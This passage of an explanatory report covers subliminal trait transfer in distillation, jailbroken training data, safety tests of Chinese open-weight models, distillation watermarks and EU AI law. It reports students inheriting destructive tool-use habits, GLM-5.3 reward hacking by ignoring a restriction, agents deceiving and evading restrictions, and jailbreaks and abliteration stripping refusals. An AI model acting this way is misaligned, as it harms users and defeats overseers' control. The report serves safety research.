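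Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained one copy, the teacher, to recognize digits. They then trained another copy, the student, from the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognize digits without having seen any.

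### Why an unrelated student should usually be safe

The proof relies on the shared starting point to replace the gap between the two models' outputs with *J*ₓΔ_T. If the student starts from a different point, the gap reflects every difference between the models, and the trait may be a tiny part of it.

In an invented example, a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output for the input (1, 2) is *a* + 2*b*. The teacher starts at (1, 1), and training on the trait raises *a* to 1.1, so its output rises from 3 to 3.1. A student that also starts at (1, 1) has an output 0.1 below the teacher's. With a learning rate of 0.1, its step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2), which raises *a* by 0.01, in the same direction as the teacher's change. A student that starts at (3, 1) has an output of 5, which is 1.9 above the teacher's, so its step lowers *a* by 0.19. This student is also learning to imitate the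 teacher, but its step depends more on its starting point than on the trait.

Claude and Llama come from separate pretraining runs and almost certainly have different architectures, so a change in Claude's weights has no direct counterpart in Llama's. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass from a closed teacher to an unrelated open-weight student. It could apply when a laboratory distills one of its own models into another version of the same base, or when someone trains an open-weight model on outputs from a modified copy of itself. The theorem does not rule out transfer between unrelated models, so that possibility has to be tested by experiment.

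### Transfer between model families

The first results fit this expectation. The Decoder reports that a trait passed through number lists from GPT-4.1 nano to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. In 2026, Feng and colleagues found a weak effect between model families. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

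*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. A system prompt such as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and the student learns an approximation of that shift. These directions reliably helped predict text from the same model but helped less with text from a different one, so part of the signal seems to be specific to each model.

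Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. In experiments on phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference, for example for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions, and researchers filter out every answer that mentions it. The preference still passes to students from other families. But Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained words that hint at Catholicism, such as "grace" and "reverence". Jailbroken outputs are also ordinary language, and their signs of compliance have not been filtered out, so a student from another family could learn from their visible content without any hidden signal.

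### Destructive habits in agents

Dang, Xie and Younis tested a more dangerous trait in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (April 2026, revised in November with new figures). They trained a teacher model, Llama 8B, on 150 tasks to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting records, when using software tools. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results. A keyword filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion, leaving about 145 plans, or some 1,600 words, to train the student.

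The researchers tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account with unusual login activity. In the main comparison, the student and teacher shared the same base model, Llama 8B. Two control students learned from teachers trained on reversible actions or on unrelated harmless tasks.

| Llama 8B model | Destructive first action, single step | Destructive first action, several steps | Several-step tests that ended in destruction |
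|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the harmless-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The controls show that the single-step result exaggerates the effect. All the teachers wrote brief plans that called for immediate action, while the original model wrote longer ones, and the students copied the brevity. A student that acts immediately will sometimes pick a destructive action without having a destructive habit. When the students could investigate before acting, the controls' first actions were close to the original model's, but those of the destructive teacher's student were not. Even so, that student rarely took destructive actions that the task explicitly prohibited.

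The results varied widely between training runs. Three runs of the main experiment gave single-step rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The average is therefore uncertain, but all three rates were above the original model's.

The evidence for transfer to another model family is weaker. When a Qwen 7B student learned from the Llama teacher, its rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended below the starting rate. The harmless-task control had raised Llama's rate by 15.2 points, so style alone could explain Qwen's rise of 9.3 points. The researchers did not test a Qwen student over several steps. In a smaller test of 20 tasks, a Qwen student did pick up a much milder trait than a habit of deleting data, the Llama teacher's preference for one file-permission command. It chose that command first 45% of the time, up from 0% before training.

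### Filtering the training data

Dang and colleagues also tried a second filter, a model that looked for any hint of destruction, but it removed only one of 1,200 plans. The students' average rate rose to 41.8%, probably because of variation between runs. The researchers had checked this filter on only eight examples, so a better one might have found more.

They could not identify what carried the habit. The filter itself may have created part of the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, depending on the run, and sometimes removed every plan for a task. The student may have learned something from which tasks remained, even if each remaining plan was harmless. However, larger models passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of their plans.

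Better filters can help when the text contains real clues. Feng and colleagues filtered a new version of the Catholicism data with a different judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Students trained on the filtered data with the smallest LoRA setting named Catholicism about half as often. Filtering is therefore worth doing to keep an inherited trait out of a student, but the student's behavior still has to be tested.

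Another defense is further training. With 200 harmless examples, Wang and colleagues eliminated the insecure-code model's misalignment on their tests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn the insecure-code task before they become misaligned, so a developer can avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. However, Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies only hide the misalignment, which returns when a prompt resembles the model's training data. A student trained on a mixture of jailbroken and ordinary outputs could likewise pass a standard test but misbehave on prompts that resemble the jailbroken part of its training data.

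### How to test a jailbroken teacher

None of these teachers closely resembles a jailbroken Claude. The destructive Llama had different weights from the original Llama, and its habit affected everything it did. A jailbroken Claude still has its ordinary, safety-trained weights. If its deeper traits passed to the student, they might include some of its caution.

The owl-loving teacher is a closer match in one respect, because it also had ordinary weights and a prompt that changed its behavior. A jailbreak might likewise shift a model's internal activity in a direction that a student could learn. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* gives some support to this idea. The researchers directly altered the internal activity of two open-weight chat models, trained students only on the models' harmless answers, and found robust transfer in tests on 100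 harmful requests. They did not use a jailbreak or a closed teacher.

A proper test would train copies of the same student on several datasets of equal size, with answers of similar length.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A jailbroken closed model's answers to harmful requests | The case of interest |
| An uncensored open-weight model's answers to the same requests | Shows whether the closed teacher matters or only the harmful content |
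| The jailbroken closed model's answers to harmless questions | Shows whether the jailbreak leaves a trace in harmless text |
| The closed model's ordinary answers to the same harmless questions | Gives the effect of normal distillation |
| Bad medical advice | Checks that the student can become broadly misaligned and that the tests would detect it |

The researchers would measure compliance with harmful requests separately from deception, harmful advice to innocent users and destructive actions in multi-step tasks. They would include some test questions in the same format as the training data. They would need to train several copies on each dataset, because the destructive Llama students varied so much. They would also need jailbroken answers in both a neutral voice and a villain's voice, since the two could have different effects. It would also help to train a student whose refusals had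 already been removed by abliteration, because losing refusals could not explain any wider change in its behavior.

Training on the jailbroken answers might increase only the student's compliance. If it also increased deception or destructive actions, and training on the uncensored model's answers did so equally, the harmful content would be the likely cause. A larger effect from the closed teacher's answers would suggest that something else about the teacher had passed to the student. Testing whether this depends on a shared base model would require repeating the experiment with a student built from the closed teacher's own base model, which only the teacher's developer could do.

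## Safety tests of released models said to be distilled

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of Zhipu's, Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models, but they can test the finished models. In tests in 2025 and 2026, government institutes and private companies found that the newer models will usually help develop software exploits (attacks that take advantage of a flaw). GLM-5.2, the one testers examined most closely, still refuses most requests with an openly malicious purpose. The tests do not show that distillation caused either behavior, and other explanations fit some of the results better.

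### GLM-5.2

The most detailed public results come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent the model 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used the public jailbreak that worked best on it out of 30 they tried. The jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed, so an attacker would have gained little from using them.

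GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on ten tasks from ExploitBench. In this benchmark, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, though. If the model refused such tasks at a true rate *r*, and the tasks were independent, the chance of seeing no refusals would be

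$$(1-r)^{10}$$

This is 5% when *r* is about 26%, so the result rules out frequent refusals but not occasional ones. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request has no openly malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this test measures willingness to comply rather than dangerous knowledge.

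CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

DeepSeek's models had done much worse a year earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The two evaluations show that accused companies' models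 can differ greatly in how well they refuse, but they don't measure one company's progress because they cover different developers.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the base model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu had the model practice hacking tasks in controlled environments. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu also trained it on another company's hacking solutions, which could also be true because a developer can use both methods. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Zhipu has not disclosed the training data.

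Zhipu says it protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters. The company designed these protections to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorized security tests. Of the three, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

Anthropic tested how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's protections. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the results for each technique. Two that left the weights unchanged worked 64% and 92% of the time, and an abliterated copy of the model complied every time. Outsiders cannot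 edit Claude's weights, so the comparison with Claude is not informative for abliteration.

Before the editing, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards it refused about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. The editing cost around $4,400 in computing time. Anthropic's statement that Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is therefore a fair description of how poorly the safeguards resist an attacker, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the released model never refuses requests.

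Blanco also repeats The Decoder's caution that the simulation ran no code. It measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would have worked. Anthropic tested ability separately with ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), close to the 56 (14%) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and says Zhipu distilled Anthropic's models, so it has a motive to portray GLM-5.3 as dangerous and derivative. Its figure for the model's ability has some independent support. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 could run code of its choosing on 7 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, or 17%, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), on the news site 日本時事新聞. If Anthropic counted complete exploits in a similar way, it did not exaggerate. The other public tests of GLM-5.3 did not check the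 64% and 92% figures, which matter more for judging the safeguards.

The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten attacks in a similar but not identical test.

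Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke rules in instruction-following tests. The testers told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular considered this a form of reward hacking, in which the model got the expected result by ignoring a restriction. A student model might take this kind of broader trait from its teacher, but nothing in the test points to a teacher as the source. Zhipu's own training tasks could have produced the same habit if they rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model found them.

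### How the test setup affects the results

In the Japanese institute's first results, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The testers read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades an exploit. They then changed three settings that control how the model's reasoning is requested and passed back to it. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. The testers do not know which change mattered most.

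The table gives scores from several testers as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Japan's institute, first setup | Japan's institute, revised setup | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21.4% | 24% | not given |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8% | 52.1% | about 61% | not tested | about 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | not retested | 38.1% | not given | not given |

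CAISI counted GLM-5.3's best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt. The scores for GLM-5.2 vary by only a few points, so the large correction for GLM-5.3 appears to have fixed a faulty test. The Japanese institute did not retest Opus 4.8 with the revised settings, so its results may overstate GLM-5.3's lead over Opus.

A similar fault could distort a refusal test. A model that never submits an exploit looks harmless in the score table whether it refused, failed or was badly set up. Testers have to read the transcripts to find out which happened. The Japanese institute also warns that failing to show an ability under one setup does not mean the model lacks it, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the tools and instructions.

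ExploitBench uses known flaws, so a model may have seen the published fixes or attacks during training. It also tests Chrome's JavaScript engine outside the browser's other protections. A high score does not show that a model could take over a real computer. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found little public evidence by October 6 that GLM-5.3 had changed the number or severity of attacks. However, victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

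### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company planned to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. The assessment gives no refusal rates and does not cover biology, openly malicious requests, or Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro.

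Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, between GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models. It never managed to run code of its choosing, whereas the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this is evidence only about small and poorly protected systems.

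UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its separate testing of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but stopped refusing when the testers tried again.

In CAISI's biology test, DeepSeek V4 and an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, both answered more sensitive questions than GLM-5.2. The three companies' models differed most clearly in biology. Testers found them about equally willing to do hacking tasks that don't mention a malicious purpose.

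### Comparing open models with guarded services

In its refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards on, including any classifiers for dangerous subjects. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding safeguards. The tests fairly compare what an attacker would face, since the public can use Claude only through Anthropic's or its partners' services but can run GLM-5.2 without filters. However, the results are a poor measure of what each model learned, because a refusal by Claude may have come from a classifier.

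CAISI's ability tests give a better idea of how the American models behave on their own, because the tests used versions with the system-level safeguards turned off and the model-level safeguards left on.

| Model | System-level safeguards | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | off | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | none added | 21.4% |

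The American models could not have earned these scores if they had refused most of the tasks, so their refusal training evidently allows a great deal of exploit work. A student model that copied Claude's behavior perfectly, including its caution, would therefore probably also build exploits when run without a classifier. The fact that GLM-5.2 builds them is not a sign that it trained on jailbroken outputs, and may not even be a sign that it is less cautious than its alleged teachers.

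The scores do not show how often the American models refused, but CAISI has the transcripts and could publish the counts. If Claude Opus 4.8 rarely refused without its classifiers, the difference in exploit tasks would come mostly from the system around the model. If it often refused, GLM-5.2's complete lack of refusals would need another explanation. The same comparison would be even more useful for biology, where the accused companies' models look weakest next to the American ones.

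### Unsafe data, weak safety training or open weights

Training data could explain why a model has weak refusals. GLM-5.2's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a developer trains a model on many jailbroken outputs and then releases it. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment, training on just 51 harmful answers removed most of a model's refusals. A model released right after such training should have complied with most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, but GLM-5.2 refused most of them.

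The results do not rule out that a model was trained on unsafe data and then retrained to refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues restored most of the refusals in DeepSeek's small distilled models with about 1,000 well-designed answers, and a large developer could easily do the same. Such retraining might also have covered hacking better than biology. Tests of a released model measure only the combined effect of all its training, so a good refusal rate is weak evidence that the data were safe.

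Ordinary distillation could also have produced some of this pattern. Student models trained on OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe when they learned from careful answers that partly engaged with a sensitive subject. Claude's answers to legitimate biology questions might similarly make a student more willing to discuss the subject without making it comply with openly harmful requests. No published test checks this for GLM-5.2.

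Alternatively, the student's developer may have done too little safety training, or aimed it at a narrow set of requests. This explanation fits CAISI's hacking results well. A developer that trains a model to reject openly malicious requests but help with authorized security work will get a model that accepts most exploit tasks, because the same work can serve an attacker or a defender. Zhipu described nearly this aim for GLM-5.3. The differences between the accused companies' models also suggest that developers' choices matter, although the companies may also have collected different data.

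The remaining explanation is that the problem comes from publishing the weights, whatever the training data. This explains why the filters are missing and why Anthropic could easily remove GLM-5.3's refusals, but not why unaltered open-weight models, such as R1-0528 and GLM-5.2, differ from each other.

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps separate these explanations, because OpenAI is not accused of training it on another company's outputs. The larger gpt-oss model consistently refused one biology test as released, but answered it after OpenAI trained it as an attacker might. A developer can therefore release an open-weight model with strong refusals, but an attacker can remove them afterwards, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with the largest Llama model.

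Models from developers not accused of distillation can also have weak refusals, even without tampering. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies did not accuse Meta, yet its Llama 3.3 70B failed to respond safely to nearly half of the prompts in Zhou and colleagues' broad test. A tester could not tell from that result alone whether Meta had distilled the model from Claude.

gpt-oss is not a perfect control either. Laboratories routinely distill their own models, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on its other models' answers. It also gave gpt-oss extensive safety training. If gpt-oss refuses more reliably than a Chinese model, the cause could be the source of the data, the amount of safety training or both.

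According to AsiaOne, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. The same report says there was no evidence that these agents had independently escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies had. Both Chinese and American models misbehave, and a count of incidents among Chinese models alone cannot show that distillation made misbehavior more common.

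### When the models were trained

Some of the alleged distillation happened too late to affect the models in these tests. The table compares the dates of the campaigns described by Anthropic and OpenAI with the models' release dates.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Alleged collection before release | Alleged collection after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about April | about 150,000 exchanges, disclosed in February | over 12.1 million in July |
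| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | none counted by Anthropic | nearly all of a campaign of over 3.4 million |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 3.4 million, disclosed in February, and part of over 23 million between May and July | the rest of that campaign, and the activity OpenAI reported on July 24 and 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Zhipu's campaign in June and July, and hacking solutions from another company's model | none reported |

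Anthropic dates Zhipu's campaign to 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive and at least one was in July, the campaign began no earlier than June 15, the day before GLM-5.2 came out, so the answers it collected could not have shaped the model that CAISI tested. GLM-5.2 may still be distilled, because the US agencies accuse Zhipu of distillation in general and their account goes back to late 2024. But there is no public count of exchanges that could explain the model's behavior.

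In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of the three Chinese models, and it also had the smallest known collection before its release. This is consistent with distillation weakening refusals. But GLM-5.2 had a one-in-three chance of ranking as most cautious by chance alone, and the companies also differ in their own training data and safety work.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 make a better comparison because they share a base and the alleged collection of hacking solutions took place mostly between the two releases. Ability rose from 3.37 to 8.34 points in the Japanese test. Willingness to build exploits had little room to rise, since GLM-5.2 already refused none of CAISI's ten tasks. These results are consistent with a transfer of skill without any loss of refusals, but also with Zhipu's account that the model improved by practicing.

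A proper control would be another copy of GLM-5.3, trained from the same base with the same practice tasks and safety data but without the collected solutions. Zhipu would need to replace those solutions with an equal amount of its own material, so that both copies received the same amount of training. Testers would then run both copies without filters on openly malicious requests, exploit tasks and biology questions. A difference between the copies would show what the collected data had added. Only Zhipu could run this experiment, and it has no obvious reason to publish a result that might confirm the accusation.

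Outsiders could run a less conclusive test with the published weights by giving GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and gpt-oss the same additional safety training and measuring how much of the difference in refusals disappeared. If nearly all of it disappeared, the developers could have fixed the weakness easily, whatever its origin. If one model kept answering biology questions, researchers would have reason to look for a cause in its earlier training that the added safety training didn't correct.

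### Whether a test can show that a model was distilled

All of this assumes that testers know which models are distilled, but that is hard to establish from a model's outputs. The simplest clue is that a model sometimes introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT. How much this proves depends on how often models that were not distilled do the same:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

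*D* means that the developer deliberately trained on Claude's answers, and *E* means that the model sometimes calls itself Claude. Suppose that *E* is true of 60% of models trained this way, and of 20% of other models because they picked up Claude's conversations from the public web. An observer who began with even odds on *D* should, after seeing *E*, move to three to one, or a 75% probability. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A developer can also use a few training examples to stop a model from calling itself Claude, so the absence of *E* proves little.

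Similar phrasing is also inconclusive evidence of distillation. Two models may sound alike because one learned from the other, because both learned from a third, or because their developers gave similar instructions to the people they hired to write examples. Comparing weights can reveal that someone built a model from Llama's published weights, but it does not help identify a closed teacher, because distillation copies a teacher's behavior without copying its weights.

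A watermark gives stronger evidence. The teacher's developer uses a secret key to mark about half of the possible tokens as "green" at each position and makes the teacher choose green tokens slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up a faint version of the preference. To test for it, the developer collects *T* tokens from the student, counts the green ones, *G*, and calculates

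$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

If the student never saw the watermark, *z* will usually be between −2 and 2. A student that picks green tokens 51% of the time gives a *z* of 2 after 10,000 tokens, which could be chance, but a *z* of 20 after a million tokens, which is too high to be chance. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so the tester must remove repeated passages that would otherwise count many times.

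Even a very high *z* shows only that watermarked text reached the student. The student's developer may have collected it through false accounts, bought it from a reseller or found it in a public dataset. The test also works only if the teacher's output was being watermarked when the text was generated, and only someone with the key can run it. If an accuser keeps the key secret, others have to trust the result unless an independent auditor checks it.

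A closed developer could also give suspected distillers answers that contain a harmless invented detail, such as a made-up name, and later ask the student about the subject. If the student's answer included the name, coincidence would be very unlikely. Irregular's tests show that GLM-5.3 can reproduce some text word for word from memory. But that text was code, which may have appeared many times in its training data. A student could easily fail to learn a detail from one answer among millions.

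These methods can distinguish jailbroken outputs from ordinary ones only if the teacher's developer prepares for it. The developer could use a separate watermark key for answers that its classifiers flag as possibly harmful but do not block. Finding that second watermark in a student would be direct evidence that harmful answers had reached its training data.

But the signal might be very weak. Suppose that a student trained entirely on text with the second watermark would choose green tokens 55% of the time, and that the effect shrinks in proportion to the share of marked text. If one answer in 4,000 carried the mark, the student would choose green tokens 50.00125% of the time, and testers would need about 26 billion tokens to reach a *z* of 4. They could do better by asking only about the harmful subjects, where those few answers would have had the most influence. But the student would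 have to be willing to answer, so a model whose developer had restored its refusals would be the hardest to check.

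## What law and contracts now require of each party

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China appears to treat jailbroken outputs as a distinct kind of training data. Each party's duties come from general rules on powerful models, defective products, contracts and negligence. Several of these rules protect the closed model's developer better than they protect an injured bystander.

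An invented case shows how the rules apply. Alder, an American company, sells access to a closed model. Birch, a Chinese company, jailbreaks the model to get answers about breaking into computer systems, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. Cedar, which does business in France and the United States, fine-tunes the weights and sells a coding assistant. One of Cedar's customers uses the assistant to break into a clinic's computers and alter its records. The altered records lead to a wrong dose, which injures a patient.

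The customer has committed a crime and owes the patient compensation, but the patient may never find the customer, or the customer may have no money. Any serious claim would therefore be against one of the three companies.

### What Birch must disclose in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that supply a general-purpose AI model in the EU as part of their business. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, individual computer calculations) to train. The company that develops the model and markets it under its own name is the provider. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as marketing, and the uploader is the provider, not the repository.

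The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Birch does not have to prepare the documentation, provide the information for other companies or appoint the representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source license. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and Birch must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A license can forbid especially dangerous uses and still qualify, but not if it requires large users to sign a separate agreement. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licenses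 for Chinese models include this requirement, so their developers may not be exempt from these duties.

Open-source providers must publish the training summary, the Act's closest equivalent to a rule on distillation. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) requires Birch to name any general-purpose model on the EU market whose outputs it trained on. This includes using another model's feedback in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, but not using a model only to clean existing data, as Anthropic says Zhipu did.

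The template has no field for how Birch obtained Alder's answers or whether they were harmful. Birch would have to describe in general terms how it kept illegal content out of its data, but that might not cover a manual for breaking into computers, which may be legal to possess. If Birch had bought recorded conversations from a reseller, it could probably list them as private third-party data, which needs only a general description, so Alder's name might not appear.

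Compliance is also uneven. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reviewed 80 published summaries and found vague and incomplete information. The EU's AI Office is investigating, according to a Euractiv report cited in the review.

### A modified model or a new one

Birch's position changes if it did not build its own base model but started from another company's open weights. The Commission then considers Birch a provider only if its training significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is

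$$M > \frac{C}{3}$$

where *M* is the compute used for the modification and *C* is the compute used to train the original model. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Suppose that the original model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and that Birch trains it on 39 million tokens, as many as the students in the chemistry experiments.

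| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Birch's training on Alder's answers | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| General-purpose model in the EU | 10²³ |
| One third of the original model's compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Original model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Presumption of systemic risk in the EU | 10²⁵ |
| Frontier model in California and New York | 10²⁶ |

Birch would need about 128,000 times as much training compute to reach the one-third line. If Birch could neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the Commission would instead set the line at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 2,000 times Birch's total compute.

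The Commission chose the one-third threshold because it expects training above that amount to change a model significantly. But the experiments on refusals and chemistry showed that much less training can make a model more dangerous. The Commission could still apply its broader test of significant change to such a model, since the threshold is only indicative. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

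The guidelines do not directly address whether Birch also modified Alder's model by training on its answers. It probably did not, because Birch never had Alder's weights, and the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model. The guidelines also exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total, which would be odd if the student were a version of the teacher. The answer may differ for a company that distills its own model, since the Commission treats a provider's later development work as part of the same model's lifecycle.

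Birch is the provider of a new model if it pretrained the student itself. If it started from someone else's weights, it may have no obligations under these rules, even if the student learned the same things from Alder.

Cedar has to apply the same one-third test to its fine-tuning and would almost certainly fall below the threshold. If it did become a provider, it would have to summarize only the data it added and name Birch's model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Cedar has separate duties as the seller of a finished assistant. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and that the rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027 or later.

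The Act does penalize missing safeguards directly in one area. A new ban covers systems marketed without reasonable measures to stop them from producing child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of real people, and providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban applies to images, video and audio, so it would not affect Cedar's coding assistant.

### Models with systemic risk

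Providers of the most advanced models must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Alder's model would probably be in this group. The Act's preamble lists circumventing safety measures among the threats to consider, so Alder probably has to take reasonable steps against jailbreaks. Alder has no stated duty to find or test models that others train on its model's answers.

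The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but this threshold is poorly suited to distillation. Birch need not count the compute Alder spent on training the teacher. It must count the compute used to generate its private training data, including discarded answers, but that adds little. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. If Alder's model has a trillion active parameters and Birch collected 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, the total is 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. Birch would also have to guess the size of Alder's model to estimate this.

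A student that is dangerous because of its teacher could therefore stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities or impact, and it then loses the open-source exemption. Birch could not avoid this designation by citing the student's refusal training, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as evidence that there is none.

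Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, order safety measures and have a model withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes compliance talks with developers as the Commission's first tool of choice. A withdrawal order could stop official downloads but would not affect private copies, and the fine would not go to the patient.

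### Product liability in Europe

The patient has a better chance of compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused an injury.

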